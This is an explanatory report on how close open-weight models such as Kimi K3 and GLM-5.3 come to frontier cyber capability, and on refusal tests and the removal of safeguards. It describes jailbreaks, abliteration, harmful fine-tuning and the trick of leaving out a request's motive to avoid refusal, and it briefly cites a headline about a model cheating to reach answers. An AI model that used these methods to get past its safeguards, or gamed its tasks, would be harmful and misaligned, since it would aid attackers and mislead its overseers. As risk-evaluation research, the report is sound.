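K3's 32% on ExploitBench is all partial credit. It often made progress towards an exploit but never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest closed models did so on about half the tasks. On the range, K3 usually stalled a little past the middle. It completed the range once, attacking a weakly defended network from start to finish without human help, which no model had done on this range before April 2026.

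Small score differences between assessments mean little. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9, two weeks before the joint assessment gave it 24%, and neither document explains the change. The 8-point gap between GLM-5.2 and K3 is more reliable because both scores come from the same assessment and the range results rank the two models in the same order.

Open-weight models had already been improving on such tests. On Cybench, an older set of capture-the-flag challenges, CAISI recorded 16.7% for the original DeepSeek R1 and 40% for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

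The K3 assessment was unusually well timed. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the institutes released their first results on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their tests. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, by contrast, came out three weeks after the weights, too late to inform the decision to release them.

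### What ten runs can show

K3's success in 1 run out of 10 does not mean that its true success rate is 10%. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

K3's one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. This is the usual 95% interval, which excludes rates that would make a result this high or this low very unlikely. The lower limit is 0.25%, because at that rate the chance of one or more successes in ten runs is only 2.5%. The upper limit is 44.5%, where the chance of one success or none is also 2.5%.

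The same calculation for a closed model with 6 successes gives a range from 26% to 88%. The two ranges overlap, so the counts of complete runs are weak evidence of a difference. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes failed runs too, and K3 is well behind on that measure.

Ten failures would not have ruled out the capability in K3 either, because a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 31%. It would take about 370 failures in a row to bring that upper limit below 1%. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At $46 each, 370 runs would cost about $17,000, which any company that can train such a model could afford.

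The low price also helps attackers, because they can afford repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Attempts against a real network would not be independent, since a failed attack may alert the defenders, but an attacker with many potential targets can spread the attempts among them.

### A common scale for different tests

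To compare models across benchmarks, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model completes the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results. Because it estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that did not all attempt the same tasks.

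CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A lead of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400), so a 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.16. If the weaker model completes a task half the time, its odds are 1. A model 200 points stronger has odds of about 3.16, or a probability of 3.16 ÷ 4.16, which is about 76%.

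In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points across five fields and Claude Opus 4.6 999, almost exactly this gap. GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Its lead of 460 points over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by about 14, with very different effects on easy and hard tasks:

| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% |

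The formula simplifies by giving each model a single ability score. A model that is good at one kind of hacking and poor at another scores somewhere in between, as with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. CAISI reduces the problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks, but it placed K3 on that scale using only ExploitBench, while it used several benchmarks for other models. K3's score therefore has a wider margin of error. Even that margin doesn't indicate how K3 would do on other kinds of cyber task, because CAISI's estimate for K3 includes none.

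K3's abilities may be uneven. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on cyber tests and offers distillation as a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. If he is right, K3 would have seen many good examples of programming but few of exploitation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks. This explanation is speculative and rests on an allegation, but if it is correct, K3 may lack specialised practice more than underlying ability, and fine-tuning can supply that practice.

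### How far behind open-weight models are

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. A developer or government can test a closed model today and use the lag to estimate when anyone will be able to download a similar one. Published estimates of the lag range from four to eight months.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
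|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | more than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | about 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |

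AISI's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber capability. AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has fewer ranges. The lag still seems to have narrowed, since it was 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

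Evaluators' estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different benchmarks. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier. CAISI, which fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that are not public, put the lag at eight months. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and by 34 points on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built. Developers can tune a model towards public tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its own estimate of the lag too short. Epoch AI's index also omits models that closed developers have built but not released.

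The counting rule affects the measured lag as much. CAISI and AISI look for a closed model of similar ability and count from its release. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one, which can be months later. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. But on the scores that Epoch AI lists, no closed model passed 151.6 until Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November 2025, five months before K2.6's release. The lag is therefore eight and a half months by the first rule and about five by the second, and both figures are correct because the rules measure slightly different things.

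Epoch AI also counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the index. The average lag is four months under this lenient rule, and six months if the open model must have the higher score.

AISI's figures are the most relevant to the risk of cyberattacks because they come from cyber tests. CAISI's eight-month figure is a useful warning that a model can look closer to the frontier than it is. Both institutes tested closed models with their system-level safeguards off, but a criminal who signs up for a closed model has to get past those safeguards, so neither institute's figures measure the gap that an attacker experiences. An open-weight model seven months behind may be more useful for an attack than a better closed model whose safeguards block the request.

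### Projecting the lag forward

In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If the lag stays constant, open-weight models would match them in August 2026 if it is four months, November if it is seven, December if it is eight, and February 2027 if it is ten, the upper figure from 2025. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce these jumps.

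Kimi K3 came three months after the closed models and was the first serious candidate to match them, but it fell short on ExploitBench. It scored 32%, while CAISI had measured 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On AISI's range, K3 completed 1 run in 10. gentic.news gives AISI's first results as 3 in 10 for Mythos Preview and 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5, but ten runs each are too few to distinguish these results from K3's. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed 6 in 10. Measured by when a model first completed the range, K3 was about three months behind, but it was far less reliable than the newer Mythos Preview.

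By October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, and six to seven months before that is late March to late April. GLM-5.3 was therefore roughly level with the April models or just short of them. The forecast of August was too early, and October or November looks about right for the index as a whole, though this does not establish that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at every kind of attack.

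A practical test in November suggests that the progress is real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 had used patches that had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. The task resembles ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 and K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution, but the browser and budget differed, so the results are not directly comparable.

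The gap appears smaller still in some tests. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a WIRED report on tests in simulated networks built by Vals, an evaluation company. A DeepSeek model with public weights met 73% of the goals, against about 81% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use. In the harder scenario, which required going through one company's network to reach another's, the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 goals and the OpenAI model met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

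But closed models have also improved, and a test that many models do well on can hide this. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected network with no planted route in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats including the absence of human or AI defenders and a configuration error that gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI has so far reported results on this range only for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of four to eight months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and May 2027, with the same doubt about whether open models can reproduce a sudden jump.

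Estimates of the lag need fresh tasks, because saturated benchmarks can make it seem to disappear. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Closed models can't improve on 100%, so open-weight models will catch up on the original benchmark even if they remain far behind on new vulnerabilities.

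### Why the scores are a lower bound

CAISI and AISI tested models largely as their developers published them. An attacker can use the published version or modify it, so the best score an attacker can reach is at least as high as the measured one, apart from measurement error. There are several reasons to expect it to be higher.

Refusals are the most obvious reason, though probably a small one for cyber tasks. CAISI kept model-level safeguards active in every model and tested no version with them removed. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, and AISI got past V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. Removing refusals could raise scores much more on biology tests, where models refuse more often.

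The evaluators also made only limited efforts to elicit the models' full capabilities. AISI did not tune its prompts or tools to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI used a standard software framework and stopped each ExploitBench attempt after 300 messages. A group interested in one target could spend far more on it.

Such a group could also have a person help the model. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. In either case, an attacker with moderate experience might get it past that point, and a score for fully autonomous attacks would not reflect that help.

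Fine-tuning can also add skill, particularly at exploit tasks, and AISI's allowance for slight underestimation does not cover that. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 200 points would bring DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and raise a 10% success rate on a task to 26%. A gain of 20 points would raise it to 11%. Tests of the published model cannot show whether the gain from fine-tuning is closer to 20 points or 200.

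The lower bound applies only to test performance, so real-world harm could still be smaller than the scores suggest. Active defenders might stop a model that completes The Last Ones on every attempt, and a model may do well on a public benchmark partly because its training data included the answers. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate further before publishing the weights, but a low score is only weak evidence of safety.

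## Refusal tests and the removal of safeguards

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests. The evaluator sends the model a fixed list of requests, such as for malware or for help with a pathogen, and a grader, usually another language model, marks each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Many evaluators repeat the test with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.2, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a test of this kind.

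For a closed model, a refusal rate is reasonable safety evidence, because customers cannot alter the version the developer tested. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that work across many requests in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both companies can still patch their models. Refusal tests are also easy to run and produce a single percentage. An evaluator only has to check whether the model tried to answer a hazardous question, and doesn't need to know the correct answer.

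Some developers of open-weight models adopted the same practice, although their users can change the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) reviewed what three of them had published. Alibaba's report on Qwen-2.5 gave low compliance rates for questions about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. Meta mentioned evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats but published neither methods nor results. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model. As far as the FAR.AI researchers knew, neither Alibaba nor Meta had tried to break the safeguards before testing.

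### How the wording changes the result

Tests of GLM-5.2 show how much a refusal rate depends on the wording of the requests. CAISI gave the model 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as planning attacks, sabotage and evading defences, and it refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

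But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks. These tasks require more dangerous skills than many of the 30 requests, but they include no stated criminal purpose. Security researchers also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them. An attacker can therefore often avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason for the request.

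Ten tasks are too few to be conclusive, but later tests of other models had similar results. CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The security company Irregular ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

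CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the US models it tested, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the US models with the system-level safeguards that the public encounters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any, as a person who downloads the weights could. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what users of each model encounter, but it doesn't show how well each developer trained refusals into the weights.

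The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports a starker result from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit: GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks and none of its dual-use biology tasks, meaning tasks that also have legitimate uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. SaferAI and CAISI probably disagree less than the headline results suggest, because a model can refuse a request to attack a hospital and still help with a dual-use task. GLM-5.2's refusal rate can also differ from what either organization measured.

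### How little it takes to remove refusals

Besides fine-tuning a model or abliterating it, people who have the weights can suppress its refusals by altering its internal state while it runs.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that a few harmful training examples could make a safety-trained model comply with dangerous requests. They also found that fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues describe how a company could weaken a model's refusals in this second way while adapting it for its own business, then publish the model or offer it online, where malicious users could find it. The company might never notice, because it has no reason to test its product with requests about weapons.

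The early results also held for larger models. Also in 2023, Lermen and colleagues efficiently undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues later tested Llama 3 models at five sizes, from 1 billion parameters up to Llama 3.1 405B. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and the modified ones with up to 95%. About fifty training examples were enough to make models at every size far more compliant.

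Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 suggests that refusals are still easy to remove from a leading model in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says that the released model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did. After Anthropic abliterated the models, the refusal rate fell to 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the modified GLM-5.3 could still do most of its normal tasks.

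An attacker may not have to modify GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this contrast because it competes with Z.ai, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The fall in refusals after modification is easier to believe, since FAR.AI had found the same pattern in models from Meta and Alibaba.

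### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards removed and the same model with them intact. Dombrowski and colleagues would ideally measure this by asking realistic dangerous questions and having experts check the answers. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They therefore estimated a model's effective dangerous capability as

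E = A × c

where A is the model's accuracy on a test of related knowledge and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. If removing the safeguards raises compliance from c₀ to c₁ and leaves accuracy unchanged, then

safety gap = A × (c₁ − c₀)

The researchers measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but cover knowledge related to dangerous work. To keep refusals from lowering the scores, the researchers used the answer option to which the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have written a refusal. To measure compliance, they generated 1,111 dangerous questions, 283 about biological weapons, and used an automated grader to judge whether the model answered.

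Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so the knowledge was already present before removal. The table shows the gap for these two models if removal raises compliance from 5% to 95%, roughly the largest change in the study. The last column adjusts for guessing, assuming four answer options, so that 25% accuracy counts as no knowledge and 100% as full knowledge.

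| Llama model | Accuracy | Safety gap | Safety gap adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The adjustment matters because a model with no relevant knowledge that answered 95% of dangerous requests would still score about 0.24 on the original measure. After the adjustment, the gap doubles from the smallest model to the largest, instead of growing by about half. The gap grows with model size on both measures, and the study found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

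Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards intact, whatever their size. A developer who tested only these versions would see almost no difference in scores between a model that fits on a laptop and one with 405 billion parameters.

The estimate multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by compliance on dangerous ones, so it is too high if a model answers the dangerous questions less accurately. Like other estimates based on question sets, it measures knowledge rather than practical skill. Two model families are also too few to establish a general rule.

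The result for the 405-billion-parameter model is less certain than the others. The researchers could not apply direct editing to it on their eight processors, so they only fine-tuned a compressed copy. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of a model's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Direct editing left the quality of the smaller models almost unchanged. A skilled attacker might therefore produce a more useful version of the largest model than the researchers did.

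Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 is a partial replication on a newer model. If GLM-5.3 took about as much compute to train as GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, the result applies to a model trained with close to 10^25 operations. The change in refusals corresponds to the compliance half of the safety gap. For capability, Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. This is better evidence of practical skill than a multiple-choice test, but it covers only cyberattacks.

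A model can have a small safety gap and still be dangerous. If a model has 85% accuracy and already complies with 90% of dangerous requests, removing its safeguards can add at most 0.085 to its score, because the published version is already almost as dangerous as the modified one. GLM-5.3 seems to be in this position for exploit work, since it refused nothing in Irregular's tests. The score without safeguards matters more for a release decision than the size of the gap.

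### What a refusal rate can support

An evaluator can infer almost nothing from a high refusal rate about the risk from a model after fine-tuning. The rate would be useful only if it differed between models that become dangerous without their refusals and models that don't. The smallest and largest Llama models both refused nearly everything, and their refusals were similarly easy to remove. An evaluator who relied on the refusal rate would miss the dangerous models whose developers had trained them to refuse well.

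A low refusal rate is more informative than a high one because it shows that an attacker does not need to modify the model, which would take a little money and some technical work. It is not evidence that the model is capable, so a developer has to read it alongside a capability test.

One argument for still taking refusals seriously is that they deter casual misuse. Tom's Hardware points out that running an abliterated GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take enormous computing power. Most people without that hardware would have to use a hosted service, where refusals still apply if the host runs the original version. CAISI's finding that public jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed also supports this argument, since someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum may get a worse answer.

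This protection is probably worth more in biology than in cybersecurity. A person who openly asks for help with a biological weapon may be refused and give up. Even a casual attacker can often get help with exploit development by describing the task without the motive. Deterring casual users also does little to stop the organised groups that could cause the most harm, because they can afford both the modification and the hardware.

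Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", which The Next Web takes to mean that safeguards matter as much as the model. This is a good reason to treat GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 differently even if their capabilities are only a few months apart. It is a weaker reason to prefer one open-weight model over another for refusing more, since users can remove the refusals of both.

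Refusal training may also show that a developer takes care. A company that has worked on refusals has at least thought about misuse, and it may be more likely to have filtered its training data or to respond when outsiders report a problem. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, but delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for extra safety work. This improvement in the company's conduct is relevant to how far a regulator should trust its other claims.

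But the risk from the weights does not depend on the developer's intentions. GLM-5.3 had the extra safety work and a refusal rate comparable to Anthropic's models, but abliteration reduced that rate to 6%. A better sign of care is whether the developer removed the refusals from a test copy before release and published what that copy could do.

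## Experiments that fine-tune a model for harm before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can simulate an attacker by training a private copy of the model not to refuse requests, training it further on dangerous tasks and measuring how well it does them. No other test before release comes as close to what the developer needs to know, because this one measures how much capability an attacker could add.

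Success in such an experiment is stronger evidence than failure. If the fine-tuned copy can do something dangerous, the developer has managed to get that capability out of the weights, and others may too. Failure is reassuring only if the developer tried about as hard as a capable attacker would and chose tasks that resemble a real attack.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public example, OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per GPU, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 30% of 10^25. The study is therefore a guide to testing models trained with 10^25 operations, but its scores come from a smaller and older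 model.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software and can collect training data on harmful subjects. The attacker can spend between $1 million and $10 million on computing but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 70 times the 10^22 FLOP that a small company could afford, and nearly a quarter of the compute used to train gpt-oss. OpenAI did not estimate how much its own fine-tuning would cost an attacker and left that for later work.

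To simulate this attacker, the researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models. They made separate versions for biology and for cyberattacks.

The researchers wanted to know whether either version would reach "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the open-weight models already available.

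### How the researchers trained the two versions

The researchers first added an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because the company's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. It added expert biology material and laboratory procedures with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have, so the experiment probably overstates what a novice could achieve alone.

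The researchers trained the model for cyberattacks on 264 capture-the-flag challenges of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty. The model could use a web browser and a terminal with standard hacking tools, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

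### The results in biology

OpenAI ran four main biology tests and compared the model with human experts on each. Most of the questions are harmless but require skills that someone making a pathogen would also need. The table combines Wallace and colleagues' results with the expert scores from OpenAI's model card.

| Test | Task | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
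| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts and level with other open-weight models |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both expert scores |
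| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts but above other open-weight models |

The long-form questions show most clearly why testing the published version is not enough. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the laboratory procedures, where refusals were not the obstacle, the model fell short of the experts even after targeted training.

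The main closed model used for comparison was o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 trained not to refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version of gpt-oss, o3 scores higher on tacit knowledge too.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, contributed four more tests on subjects such as virology and work with pathogens. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included longer tasks and manual testing, gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave less thorough answers.

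The researchers tried to raise the scores by having the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer, but this didn't help. An attacker who only uses more computation on such questions would probably not gain much either.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with untouched rivals

The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model on OpenAI's biology tests, though its lead was often small. It was level with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. It was clearly ahead of all the open-weight models from other developers only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss was also ahead of them.

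But only gpt-oss received the extra training. The researchers tested the other open-weight models without fine-tuning and mostly without a browser, because they lacked the capacity to treat every model the same way. Some of the lead may therefore come from OpenAI's training rather than from gpt-oss. On most of the tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss without a browser.

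This imbalance probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over existing models than it was, so the comparison is a cautious estimate of marginal risk. But the other models could also be more capable than their scores indicate. If R1 or Kimi K2 would gain as much from the same training, the open-weight models already released were closer to the High level than anyone had measured.

The estimate of marginal risk also depended on when the models were compared. When SecureBio did its assessment, R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and in OpenAI's follow-up tests they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. SecureBio did not repeat its tests on these newer models.

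The 2025 paper concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but did not significantly advance the frontier. According to the paper, this finding contributed to the decision to release the model. In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release is limited.

### The results in cybersecurity

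Fine-tuning helped much less with cyberattacks. On the professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points lower than the ordinary version of o3.

Part of the explanation is that the two changes that helped most in biology, removing refusals and adding a browser, could help little here. The original gpt-oss never refused a cyber task in these tests. The browser was rarely useful, since the model did not try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something that helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills, so the researchers were not surprised that more hacking practice added little.

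They then tried other methods, including training on a stronger internal model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next moves. None improved the score by more than four points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P(k) is the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts, p is the success rate for one attempt, and α reflects how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones, because the model keeps making the same mistakes. With a 5% success rate per attempt, a hundred attempts would solve more than 99% of challenges in the independent case but only 40% when α is 0.5.

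The researchers estimated from the fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts is practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers, but much less practical against a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts are likely to attract attention.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. This shows that gpt-oss could not reliably carry out a whole attack, but it does not show how the models compare, because they all scored zero.

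A score of zero also doesn't show that the model would always fail. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation, and 30 failures on one network are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 11.6%. The failures on all five networks make such a high rate less likely, but they don't rule it out for the easiest network.

The finding that fine-tuning added little in cybersecurity may not hold for newer models. In reinforcement learning, a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts has less than a 2% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that succeeds in 10% has an 81% chance. When attempting complete attacks, the gpt-oss model was close to the first case. Kimi K3, which completed a 32-step simulated attack once in ten runs, is closer to the second, so further training might improve it much more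 than it improved gpt-oss.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They received an early draft, details of the training data and results from fine-tuning an earlier model, o4-mini, and met the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they considered urgent. OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones.

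Several of these changes affected the evidence. OpenAI added the laboratory procedures with planted errors to the training data, built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not online, and replaced an outdated virology test. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI retested all the models on a corrected version. It also reported results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed, which lets readers separate the effect of compliance from that of extra skill.

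OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts on every evaluation. OpenAI had done this on some evaluations and expected little benefit from doing it on the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it imperfectly represents real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.

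The remaining proposal was to measure how much an open-weight model adds when a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless tasks in its tests, so the comparison would not show how useful an open model would be for real malicious work. The objection is fair, but it also means that the whole experiment can't measure one of the main reasons an attacker would want an open-weight model, which is that it will do things a closed model refuses to do.

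METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and only partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them.

This gap weakens the study's main safety argument, which is that gpt-oss remained below o3 and that o3 was below High. METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. The argument therefore depended heavily on a single test of error-finding, although o3 later fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench too. OpenAI was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell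 how far below High o3 was.

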